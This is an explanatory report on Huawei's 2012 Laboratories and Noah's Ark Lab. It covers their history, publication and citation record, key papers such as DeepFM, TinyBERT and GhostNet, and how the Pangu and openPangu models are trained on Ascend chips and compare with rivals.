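# Huawei's 2012 Laboratories: AI Research Record and Influence on Chinese AI

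## The laboratories and their published research

The 2012 Laboratories are the central research organisation of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips. They do longer-range research than the company's product divisions, in fields from optical networking to artificial intelligence. Noah's Ark Lab, one of the laboratories, does much of the AI research. Its staff wrote several of Huawei's best-known papers and helped build Pangu, the company's family of large AI models. Huawei created the 2012 Laboratories in 2011 and opened Noah's Ark Lab in Hong Kong a year later.

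### Founding and purpose

In July 2012, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told experts from the laboratories that he expected a flood of data and wanted the company to be ready for it. Telecom Lead's *Huawei chairman Ren Zhengfei talks about telecom innovation, Cisco, Microsoft, Apple, etc* excerpts the discussion. Ren assumed that data traffic would grow until the "information pipe" was as wide as the Pacific, and that Huawei needed a Noah's Ark to get through it. He called this a gamble and named Nortel, the failed Canadian equipment maker, as a company that had bet wrong. He also asked for patience with basic research, since a theoretical breakthrough takes twenty or thirty years to produce results, and said that Huawei had never asked its researchers to compete on the number of papers they wrote.

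By May 2012 the new laboratory was recruiting people with doctorates in computer science. Its notice, *Job Opportunities at New Research Lab in Hong Kong* (2012), listed machine learning, natural language processing, recommendation systems and the mining of very large datasets among the laboratory's fields. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), Qiang Yang, a machine-learning researcher there, set up the laboratory. By 2016 Huawei's phones, telecom networks and cloud services used the laboratory's methods, according to the company's announcement of a US$1 million research fund for the University of California, Berkeley (Huawei 2016). Around 2019 Shine, a Shanghai news site, reported that the laboratory had more than 300 scientists in 12 cities.

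### Chips, cloud and the US restrictions

HiSilicon is Huawei's wholly owned chip-design company. Its longtime head, He Tingbo, took charge of Huawei's chip development in 2003 with an annual budget of $400 million, Che and Baptista report for Reuters. She has been president of both HiSilicon and the 2012 Laboratories, according to Huawei's biography *Ms. He Tingbo*, and now runs Huawei's semiconductor department. In the 2012 discussion, Ren told the laboratories' experts to buy American high-end chips wherever they could and to keep Huawei's own designs for "disaster recovery", in case foreign suppliers one day refused to sell.

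In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant US companies needed government approval to sell to it, as Ren explained in Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with Chinese Media*. That month He Tingbo told staff in a memo that HiSilicon had spent years on a backup plan for such a ban, according to Li's *Meet Teresa He*. A more damaging restriction followed in 2020, when the US extended the rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software. This cut HiSilicon off from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had produced its most advanced designs. A year later Ren still wanted the chip unit to grow, according to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei emphasizes innovation, basic sciences after one-year chip ban* (2021), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In October 2022 the US restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips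 and the equipment to make them, adding to the restrictions specific to Huawei.

Ascend is Huawei's most important chip line for AI. Ascend processors, which Huawei also calls neural processing units (NPUs), do the work that most of the world's AI developers do with graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Because of Ascend, Huawei's AI research attracts much more attention than its citation record would suggest. Few other organisations train large models on Chinese chips and publish so much about how they do it.

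Huawei Cloud, by contrast, is a business that rents out computing power and sells AI services, including Pangu models, to companies and governments. It also releases models under its own name. In November 2026 it published CloudRobo-WM1.2, an open model built for Ascend that predicts the results of physical interactions and generates a robot's movements, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Cloud Launches 'Industry AI Dream Factory' and Open-Sources Embodied World Model* (2026). A "Huawei model" may therefore come from the laboratories, the cloud business or several units together.

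Huawei reorganised its AI work again in 2025. It set up a separate unit inside the 2012 Laboratories for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. A recruitment advertisement for the unit appeared that October, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese tech giant bolsters AI ambitions with new foundation model division*. Huawei reshaped its cloud division around AI in the same period, according to KrASIA's *Huawei doubles down on AI research* (2025). Richard Yu, head of the consumer business, took over Pangu in autumn 2025 after a reorganisation of the original team, and responsibility for the model has since extended well beyond Noah's Ark Lab. Yu later conceded publicly that Pangu had not performed well enough, as reported in Digitimes' *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit*.

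### How large language models work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It learns by predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make them more accurate. A conventional "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, determine how much arithmetic each token requires. A model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters needs the memory of a 100-billion-parameter dense model but roughly the arithmetic of a 10-billion-parameter one. The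 design is attractive to anyone short of computing power, though traffic between chips that hold different experts adds overhead.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, others can download the parameters and run the model themselves. The developer may still restrict use through the licence, and may keep the training data and code private.

### Publication and citation counts

The fullest recent count of Huawei's research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracked companies' AI activity with a tool called PARAT, which it retired in May 2026. Its profile, *Huawei*, covers 2015 to 2025 and treats the company as a whole, without separating Noah's Ark Lab from the cloud business, the chip unit or any other part.

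| Measure, 2015–2025 | Huawei | Rank in PARAT |
|---|---|---|
| AI research articles | 4,891 | 4th |
| Articles at top AI conferences | 1,475 (30% of the articles) | 6th |
| Highly cited articles | 846 (17%) | 7th |
| Citations per AI article | 33.35 | 123rd |

Huawei ranks slightly lower as the measure moves from volume towards selectivity, and far lower on average citations per article. Much of that last drop occurs because PARAT ranks small firms alongside large ones, and a single famous paper can give a small firm a high average. A company with ten articles, nine cited ten times each and one cited 1,000 times, would average 109 citations per article, more than three times Huawei's average. Its total would be only 1,090 citations, compared with about 163,000 for Huawei. A company that publishes nearly five thousand papers will also publish many routine ones, and these lower Huawei's average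 even though other researchers cite 846 of its papers heavily.

Citations also take years to build up, and Huawei's AI output grew by 22% between 2020 and 2023, so its newer papers have had less time to be cited. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, criticise earlier studies for ignoring this delay and for relying on simple averages or medians. They also found that AI papers with a company author receive significantly more citations than purely academic ones. Huawei is therefore best compared with other large companies, since a comparison with universities would flatter it.

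*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), a study by the research group Epoch, compared leading companies' AI publications from 2010 to mid-2023. Huawei ranked fourth by number of papers but did poorly on citations per author. To allow for the age of papers, the study counted only citations received in the year of publication and the following three years, then divided each year's total by the number of distinct authors the company had that year. Microsoft averaged 26 citations per author and DeepMind 47. Huawei, Baidu and most other Chinese firms fell well below Microsoft, though SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, reached 37.

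The recent dates of Huawei's papers therefore cannot explain the whole gap, at least for that period. The choice of database does not seem to explain it either. OpenAlex, which the study used, recorded about half as many citations as Semantic Scholar, but Huawei's shortfall matched the average. The result also held when Cottier and colleagues looked only at 2017 to 2023. Tencent improved enough in those years to rival Microsoft, but Huawei did not. Dividing by authors penalises a company that puts many engineers' names on papers, and the study ends before the recent surge of Chinese open-weight models. The study is best read as history, but it suggests that Huawei's influence lagged behind the number of papers it published.

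According to the Emerging Technology Observatory profile, AI made up 31.3% of Huawei's public research but only 6.1% of its patent filings. Huawei still ranked fifth among the companies in PARAT, with 5,535 AI-related patents. Natural language processing, the field that includes language models, accounted for 720 of the AI articles. These averaged about 34 citations each, almost exactly the company average, so language research had not stood out from the rest of Huawei's work in citations.

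### Three influential papers

Averages don't show which papers other researchers built on. Noah's Ark Lab wrote three of the best known of these with university partners, and each had been cited well over a thousand times by 2025.

*DeepFM*, published in 2017 by Guo and colleagues from Noah's Ark Lab and the Harbin Institute of Technology, addresses click prediction, the task of estimating how likely a user is to click on an app or advertisement. The useful signals are often combinations of features. For instance, people download food-delivery apps at mealtimes, so the type of app and the hour together predict clicks better than either does alone. Google's 2016 Wide & Deep design paired a neural network with a simple linear model, but engineers had to choose the combinations for the linear part by hand.

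DeepFM replaces that linear part with a factorization machine. This older technique learns a short vector v for every feature and scores each pair of features by the inner product of their vectors. With x for the features and w for their individual weights, the pairwise part computes

y_FM = ⟨w, x⟩ + Σ ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ x_i x_j, summed over all pairs i < j.

A neural network reads the same vectors and looks for more complicated combinations. The model adds the two outputs and converts the sum to a probability. Because both parts share one set of vectors, they train together from raw data, with no hand-made combinations. Guo and colleagues tested the model on a public advertising dataset and on records from Huawei's own app store. DeepFM's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click, was higher than the best competing model's by 0.25% on the advertising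 data and 0.37% on the app store data. These margins are small, but an app store makes a huge number of such predictions, and the design was simple enough for other companies to copy.

Jiao and colleagues at Noah's Ark Lab and Huazhong University of Science and Technology released *TinyBERT* in 2019. It shrinks BERT, Google's 2018 language model for tasks such as classifying sentences and answering questions, through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Many earlier students copied only the teacher's final answers, but TinyBERT's four layers also learn from every third layer of the teacher's twelve. Training penalises the squared difference between the two models' attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on every other token, and between their internal representations. Because the student's representations are narrower, a learned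 matrix first expands them to the teacher's width.

The student goes through distillation twice, first on general text and then on enlarged data for the particular task. The resulting model had 14.5 million parameters, compared with 109 million for its teacher, BERT. It ran 9.4 times as fast and kept more than 96.8% of BERT's score on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. BERT is tiny by current standards, but in 2019 it was too demanding for most phones, and TinyBERT did much to fix that.

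Han Kai and Wang Yunhe of Noah's Ark Lab led *GhostNet*, a 2020 paper whose co-authors included a researcher at the University of Sydney. An image-recognition network turns a picture into many "feature maps", grids that mark where patterns such as edges occur. The team noticed that many of these maps are nearly identical, and reasoned that a network could produce some of them with less computation. A Ghost module computes some of the maps with an ordinary convolution, which slides a small filter over every input map. It then makes the remaining "ghost" maps by running a simpler filter over each map it has computed.

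In a layer that takes in 64 maps and puts out 128, each 28 by 28 points, an ordinary convolution with 3-by-3 filters needs 128 × 28 × 28 × 64 × 9 multiplications, about 57.8 million. A Ghost module computes half the output maps in full, which takes 28.9 million. It makes each of the others from a single existing map instead of all 64 inputs, so that half needs only 64 × 28 × 28 × 9, about 0.45 million. The total is 29.4 million, a reduction by a factor of 1.97. GhostNet mostly uses 1-by-1 filters for the maps it computes in full. These already need fewer multiplications, and on the same layer the reduction would fall to a factor of about 1.75. The complete network reached 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification test, against 75.2% for Google's MobileNetV3 with a similar amount of computation.

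All three papers adapt an existing design, largely from Google, so that it needs less computation or is easier to use in a product. This work suits a company that sells phones and runs an app store. The papers have had little influence on today's leading language models. Cottier and colleagues listed 26 innovations behind the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023, from the Transformer architecture to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Google originated 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. Huawei originated none, although it developed one of the ten models, PanGu-Σ.

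The list is a rough guide, and its compilers call their choices somewhat arbitrary. It deliberately excludes recommendation and vision, and therefore DeepFM and GhostNet, and it does not cover compression, TinyBERT's field. TinyBERT has the strongest case for inclusion of the three, because distillation is now a routine way to make small language models. But Hinton, Vinyals and Dean had popularised the idea at Google in 2015, and developers today mostly train the student model on the teacher's written answers or token probabilities. Few use TinyBERT's method of matching attention maps layer by layer.

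### Researchers who left

Research also spreads when researchers change jobs. An early example from Noah's Ark Lab is Qiang Yang, who later took part in a joint AI laboratory of HKUST and WeChat, the messaging service of Huawei's rival Tencent.

The most prominent recent departure is Wang Yunhe, one of the two lead researchers on GhostNet. Wang came to Noah's Ark Lab as an intern in 2017, joined Huawei the next year after a doctorate at Peking University, and became the lab's director in March 2025. Wang led the release of Pangu 5.5 that June. Weeks later, a public dispute began over whether another model, Pangu Pro MoE, had copied from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Wang's resignation in March 2026 brought the dispute back into the news (Digitimes, *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*). Within two weeks Wang had registered Jiyuan Lvdong Technology, which develops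 AI agents, with Han Kai, a former chief researcher at the lab, as chief technology officer. By June investors valued the company at US$100 million, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*.

According to the same report, at least ten specialists left Huawei over two to three years to found companies in AI, chips or robotics. Most of those it names came from other parts of the company. Deng Taihua, a former vice president, and Peng Zhihui, a star recruit, founded the robot maker AgiBot in 2023. Chen Yilun, once chief technology officer for autonomous driving, co-founded TARS, which raised US$455 million in a single round in April 2026. Ji Yu, who had worked on the compiler that translates AI models into instructions for Ascend processors, now runs a chip start-up, Xingyun Integrated Circuits, which has raised more than 400 million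 yuan (about US$59 million). Huawei needs people with Ji's compiler expertise, because training a large model on Ascend depends as much on such software as on the chips.

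## How the Pangu models are trained on Ascend processors

Huawei trained its first very large language model, PanGu-α, in 2021 with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen. The dense model had 200 billion parameters and used up to 2,048 Ascend 910 processors, but it trained on only about 40 billion tokens, while OpenAI had used 300 billion for the slightly smaller GPT-3. In 2023, Huawei researchers built PanGu-Σ by upcycling a 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α, expanding its trained weights into a larger MoE model instead of starting from scratch. PanGu-Σ had 1.085 trillion parameters and trained on 329 billion tokens in about 100 days, with only 512 processors. Huawei's main models since 2025 have trained on 13 trillion tokens or more. Runs of that length occupy thousands of processors for months, so instability and idle time are very expensive.

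### Instability in deep models

Pangu Ultra, which Huawei announced in April 2025, is a dense model with 135 billion parameters and 94 layers. Huawei's Pangu team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend NPUs and published the details in *Pangu Ultra* (2025).

Each training step measures the error in the model's predictions, called the loss. It then computes gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Sometimes the loss suddenly jumps. Many runs recover from these spikes, but the Pangu team found that some of them do lasting damage and that deeper models are more prone to them.

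A Transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a running total for each token. Each layer takes this total as input and adds its output back to it. Most models normalise each layer's input, rescaling it to a standard size, but they don't normalise its output. Over 94 layers, oversized outputs can build up and make the gradients fluctuate.

Sandwich normalisation, which the developers of the image generator CogView introduced in 2021, rescales the additions as well. The total can still grow in a deep model, simply because there are so many of them. Huawei's depth-scaled version therefore makes each addition start smaller when the model has more layers:

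h ← h + Norm(γ, F(Norm(h))), with γ = c/√L at the start of training.

Here h is the running total, F is the attention or feed-forward part of a layer, L is the number of layers and γ sets the size of the addition. The constant c is 0.283 for attention and 0.432 for the feed-forward part, so in a 94-layer model γ starts at about 0.029 and 0.045. If the additions are roughly independent, the sum of L of them is about √L times as large as a single addition, so dividing each by √L keeps the total about the same size at any depth.

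The full training run had no loss spikes, but this is weak evidence for the new normalisation, because the team did not train a second 135-billion-parameter model without it and had also reduced the parameters' random starting values. The smaller controlled tests are more convincing. A 13-billion-parameter model with conventional normalisation had clear spikes over 300 billion tokens, while the same model with Huawei's method trained smoothly and scored 45% instead of 42% on a set of English tests. A 1.6-billion-parameter model with 94 layers, as many as Pangu Ultra, still had some spikes with ordinary sandwich normalisation but none with the depth-scaled version, so the factor of √L seems to matter.

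Some individual values inside Pangu Ultra still reached about 1,000. Huawei's later MoE model *openPangu-R-72B-2512* reduces such peaks to about 100, according to its model card. It does this with a "sink", an artificial token that can receive attention when no real token is relevant. Smaller peaks also make it easier to store the finished model in fewer bits.

### Uneven load between processors

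An MoE model spreads its experts over many processors. If the router sends most tokens to experts on one processor, the others finish early and wait. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) deals with this by dividing the experts into equal groups and making the router choose the same number from each.

Suppose that eight experts sit on four processors, two on each, and that every token needs four experts. The router gives each expert a score for one particular token:

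| Processor | Scores of its experts | Chosen by ordinary routing | Chosen by grouped routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 and 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary routing picks the four highest scores, so processor A does twice its share of the work and D does none. If many tokens resembled this one, the layer would take about twice as long as it would with an even load. Grouped routing guarantees an even load, but it has to replace the expert scoring 0.8 with one scoring 0.3. The real model has 64 experts in eight groups and picks one from each group.

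Pangu Pro MoE, the model in the dispute over copying from Qwen, has 72 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. Huawei trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 NPUs.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a much larger model, with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. The team used softer methods to balance the load across this model's experts. During training, a penalty discourages the router from overusing a few of them. In tests on a 20-billion-parameter model, a strong penalty balanced the load better but also raised the loss, so the team looked for a compromise.

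Another common method drops tokens when an expert is full. With each expert's capacity set at 1.5 times the average load, this method dropped about 6% of tokens in the 20-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 718-billion-parameter one. Dropping tokens made the smaller model worse, and the team chose to keep them all. The team's software instead predicts each expert's load from recent steps and moves experts between NPUs, which made training about 10% more efficient.

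### Communication and memory

Even with a balanced load, processors spend time waiting for data. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures how much of their capacity goes into useful work:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of processors × peak operations per second of each).

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two for the prediction and four for computing the gradients.

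Pangu Ultra reached an MFU of 52%. The team ran 128 copies of the model in parallel and split each copy's layers into eight consecutive stages on different processors. A stage can't start until the one before it has passed on some work, so processors sit idle at the start and end of each step. With p stages and n portions of work, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + n). For eight stages and 16 portions, this is 7/23, or about 30%. The team then gave each processor six smaller, non-adjacent pieces of the model instead of one large block. This divided the work more finely and cut the idle share to 7/(7 + 96), or about 6.8%. Further changes, such as sending data while calculations were still running, raised MFU from about 43% to 52%.

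Pangu Ultra MoE was harder to run efficiently because tokens must travel to their experts and back in every MoE layer. To find a model shape that suited the chip, the team first simulated about 10,000 configurations on the Ascend 910B. It picked the fastest, which had 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 experts in each MoE layer. This design is very close to that of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 has the same number of layers and experts but a width of 7,168, and one of the eight finalists in Huawei's search had exactly these dimensions. Pangu's extra width suits Ascend, which has a lot of computing power relative to its memory and network speed.

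The team then reduced traffic over the slow links between servers. In the usual scheme, a token's data goes separately to each of its eight experts. Huawei's scheme sends the data once to each of three other servers, then on to the experts over the fast links inside those servers. By the team's formulas, this cuts the traffic between servers from eight units per token to three. Most of the remaining transfers happen during calculations, so they add little time.

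Memory was also short. Training has to keep many intermediate results until it computes the gradients. The team discarded those that were quick to recalculate and moved some others temporarily to the servers' main memory. Together, the changes had a large effect:

| | Starting point | After optimisation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend NPUs | about 4,000 | about 6,000 | 1.5 |
| MFU | 18.9% | 30.0% | 1.6 |
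| Tokens per second | 0.61 million | 1.46 million | 2.4 |
| Tokens per second per NPU | 153 | 243 | 1.6 |
| Days to process 13 trillion tokens | 247 | 103 | |

Total speed rose by a factor of 2.4. Adding processors accounted for a factor of 1.5, and each processor became about 1.6 times as productive, which the team attributes to software. The cumulative gain per processor was 15.8% after saving memory, 28.6% after overlapping communication with calculation, 49.2% after speeding up the CPUs that issue instructions to the NPUs, and 58.7% after merging small operations into larger ones. Speeding up the CPUs gave the largest gain, which means that much of the lost time had little to do with the speed of the AI chips.

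Later in May 2025, Huawei raised the MFU from 30% to 41%, according to *华为揭秘国产算力+国产模型的全流程自主可控训练实践* (赵, 2025), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. On the same 6,000 NPUs, that would shorten the 103 days to about 75. An MFU of 41% is still well below Pangu Ultra's 52%, but the MoE model needs less than a third of the arithmetic per token. Even at 30%, it would process about twice as many tokens per processor as Pangu Ultra in the same time, assuming similar chips.

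### openPangu-2.0

Huawei released the weights of openPangu-2.0-Pro on 31 July 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026), the model has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, and was trained on about 34 trillion tokens. It can take in 512,000 tokens at once.

Huawei's technical report describes training the 505B openPangu model on clusters of CloudMatrix 384 machines, according to a detailed summary in 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). Each machine joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers through a fast network with shared memory, according to Xiao and colleagues' *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). The training software keeps the heaviest data traffic inside each machine and sends as little as possible between machines. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) says the whole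 pre-training run took place on Ascend 910B processors. The technical report is the better authority, so the 910B is probably a mistake. The two chips are easy to confuse because a 910C contains two dies similar to the 910B's.

This is not the first open-weight model above 500 billion parameters trained without Nvidia GPUs, although Open Source For You suggests it may be. In October 2025, Huawei had already released the weights of a 718-billion-parameter model trained on Ascend, as 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025) announced.

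The smaller openPangu-2.0-Flash has 92 billion parameters, with 6 billion active. 智东西's article misprints the total as 9.2 billion, but the file size confirms the higher number. At two bytes per parameter, 92 billion parameters should take up about 184 gigabytes, and the uncompressed version in *openPangu-2.0-Flash-GGUF*, a conversion by the independent developer mrexodia, takes up 183.

#### Attention and other components

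In ordinary attention, each new token draws on every earlier one, which becomes very slow and takes a lot of memory in long texts. To save memory, openPangu-2.0-Pro stores a compressed record of earlier tokens using multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Two-thirds of the layers also use a sliding window, which means they use only nearby tokens. The remaining third use DSA, in which a fast "indexer" scans the whole text and selects the tokens that seem most relevant. In the Flash model, the indexer selects 2,048 tokens, according to mrexodia. That is about 0.4% of a full 512,000-token input.

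The indexer and the number 2,048 match DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek released in September 2025, although Open Source For You expands DSA as "Decoupled Sparse Attention". Mixing sliding-window layers with layers that attend to the whole text was not new either. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with five window layers for each global one. Richard Yu's narrower claim, that Huawei was the first to combine sliding windows with DSA in separate layers, fits the evidence.

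Several other parts of openPangu-2.0-Pro came from elsewhere. Multi-token prediction, which DeepSeek-V3 had already used, lets the model predict three extra tokens at a time, which speeds up text generation. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections replace the single running total in a Transformer with several (four in Huawei's model) and limit how they mix so that signals don't grow out of control. This is much the same problem that Huawei's depth-scaled normalisation addresses. DeepSeek developed these connections from a ByteDance idea and also used them in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

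The optimiser, the method that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, is Muon. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published it in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI adapted it for large language models. Muon adjusts each update so that a few directions don't dominate it, which often speeds up learning. But it needs to process a whole matrix of parameters together, and large training runs split these matrices between processors, so the processors have to exchange more data. Huawei's engineers ran these exchanges during other calculations to reduce the delay. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) is also about making Muon efficient on large Ascend systems.

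#### Training stages

Pre-training had three stages, according to 智东西. The model first trained on 25 trillion tokens of general text, then on 8 trillion meant to improve reasoning and programming. The last 1.4 trillion included long documents and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned from example answers. Huawei then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train separate specialist models for reasoning, general questions, agent tasks and coding. Keeping them separate prevents training in one field from interfering with another. Finally, on-policy distillation combined the specialists into a single model. This model generates its own answers, and the specialists act as teachers, evaluating each answer token by token so that it learns to correct its own mistakes. In January 2026, Xiaomi had described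 a similar method with several teacher models.

Huawei published its pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning code in September 2026, as TechNode reported in *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Few developers of large open-weight models release so much. The reinforcement-learning code builds on VERL, an open-source framework from ByteDance, and supports the GRPO and GSPO algorithms, according to 李 (2026) in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*. DeepSeek invented GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. GSPO is a variant from Alibaba's Qwen team.

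Huawei has therefore mostly adopted ideas about model design from other developers, especially DeepSeek. Its own contributions are mainly ways to keep training stable and make these designs run well on Ascend. Huawei may soon use its models for some of that work. In November 2026 Huawei Cloud began offering openPangu-2.1-Pro, whose improvements include writing low-level code for Ascend chips, according to 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026).

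### How much computing power the models used

Multiplying the operations per token, six times the active parameters, by the number of training tokens gives a rough estimate of training compute.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 200 billion | 40 billion | 5 × 10²² |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Pro MoE | 16 billion | 13 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
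| Pangu Ultra MoE | 39 billion | about 18 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 | 15 billion | 24 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 18 billion | 34.4 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The estimates leave out post-training, failed experiments and part of the attention computation. The estimate for Pangu Ultra MoE is less certain than the others because 赵 gives its training data as "18TB", which probably means 18 trillion tokens. The Pangu Ultra estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ matches the Pangu team's own comparison, which put the model's training compute at about 29% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B.

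openPangu-2.0-Pro thus used roughly a third as much training compute as Pangu Ultra, although it is more than a year newer and trained on 2.6 times as many tokens. The saving comes from its design, since each token passes through 18 billion parameters instead of 135 billion. At the speed Pangu Ultra MoE reached on 6,000 older 910B chips, its pre-training would have taken about four months.

Huawei could probably have trained a larger model than openPangu-2.0, but it had other uses for its chips. When Yu presented the model in June 2026, he said its size was modest because much of Huawei's computing power went to other Chinese companies and Huawei kept only a very limited amount for itself, according to IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026). He also cited the high cost of computing and said Huawei cared more about response time and throughput.

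## How the models compare with Qwen, DeepSeek and Western models

In 2025 Huawei reported that its largest models matched DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that had made DeepSeek famous that January. Huawei published far less about how openPangu-2.0 compares with its rivals, and it concedes that the model clearly trails the best ones on complex software engineering. There is strong evidence that one of the 2025 models, Pangu Pro MoE, reused weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, though Huawei denies this.

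### Huawei's results in 2025

Huawei's report on Pangu Ultra gave these scores after reasoning training:

| Test | What it contains | Pangu Ultra | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 competition mathematics problems | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 500 mathematics problems | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | 74.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | recent programming problems | 66.5 | 65.9 |
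| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| ArenaHard | open-ended requests, graded by another model | 91.5 | 92.3 |

Pangu Ultra and DeepSeek-R1 were roughly level. BestHub's *Huawei Pangu Ultra* says that the model "surpasses" DeepSeek-R1 on the first four tests, and it did score higher on all four. But its one-point lead on AIME is less than a third of a problem, and its lead on GPQA-Diamond is about five questions. Pangu Ultra also needed more computation to run, with 135 billion active parameters against DeepSeek-R1's 37 billion.

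DeepSeek moved ahead again in late May 2025, less than two months after Huawei announced Pangu Ultra. It released an updated R1 and reported scores of 91.4 on AIME 2024 and 81.0 on GPQA-Diamond.

Pangu Ultra MoE followed in May, and Huawei described it as comparable to DeepSeek-R1. This was the more impressive result because the model has 39 billion active parameters and so needs about as much arithmetic per token as R1. The paper on a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE*, reports better results than Alibaba's dense Qwen3-32B with half as many active parameters.

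Huawei reported all these results itself. Developers choose which tests to publish, how long a model may reason and how to word the questions, and these choices can easily change a score by more than the margins in the table. Some outside support came in September 2025, when SuperCLUE, a Chinese organisation that tests language models, placed the 718-billion-parameter openPangu model among its top three open models.

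### openPangu-2.0 and its current rivals

Huawei's technical report on openPangu-2.0 does not compare the model with other companies' models. When Open Source For You covered the release in August 2026, no independent benchmark organisation had verified Huawei's performance claims.

Scores for other models give some idea of the competition. The model card *Nex N2.5 Pro*, from another developer, lists results for DeepSeek, Qwen and Western models side by side, but not for openPangu:

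| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87.9 | 86.6 | 89.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 55.4 | 67.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 62.8 | 69.3 | 73.7 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 74.1 | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, as a rating) | 1580 | 1717 | 1831 |

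The three models are almost level on Terminal-Bench but far apart on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests them on real problems in software projects. Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by almost 24 points on SWE-Bench Pro. A developer could therefore look competitive by publishing only its Terminal-Bench score. Huawei's concession concerns the kind of work in which even the strongest Chinese models trail, so openPangu-2.0-Pro is probably well behind the Western leaders. Without a score from the same test and settings, nobody can say how far behind it is, or whether it also trails DeepSeek and Qwen.

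The Western models have improved further since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first among the 66 models tracked on LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* page, with a score of 93.0. Anthropic reported that score in November 2026, averaging five runs at its highest effort setting, so it is not strictly comparable with the scores in the table.

### Licence, code and adoption

Anyone can download openPangu-2.0-Pro from GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, or use it through Huawei Cloud. Huawei released its 72-billion-parameter model of December 2025 under version 1.0 of the openPangu licence, which is described in its own text as permissive but reportedly bars use in the European Union. Such a ban would rule the model out for many international companies. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, neither of which limits where a model can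 be used.

In September 2026, Huawei released training code designed for Ascend systems, according to TechNode. The code is most useful to Chinese developers who already have Ascend chips or expect to need them, and much less useful to a university with a few Nvidia GPUs.

Outside developers have started to close this gap for people who only want to run the models. Open Source For You reported efforts to convert openPangu-2.0-Pro for Nvidia GPUs. The developer mrexodia converted the smaller Flash model to work with llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. One version stores each parameter in four to five bits, which reduces the model to roughly 55 gigabytes, small enough for a desktop computer with a lot of memory.

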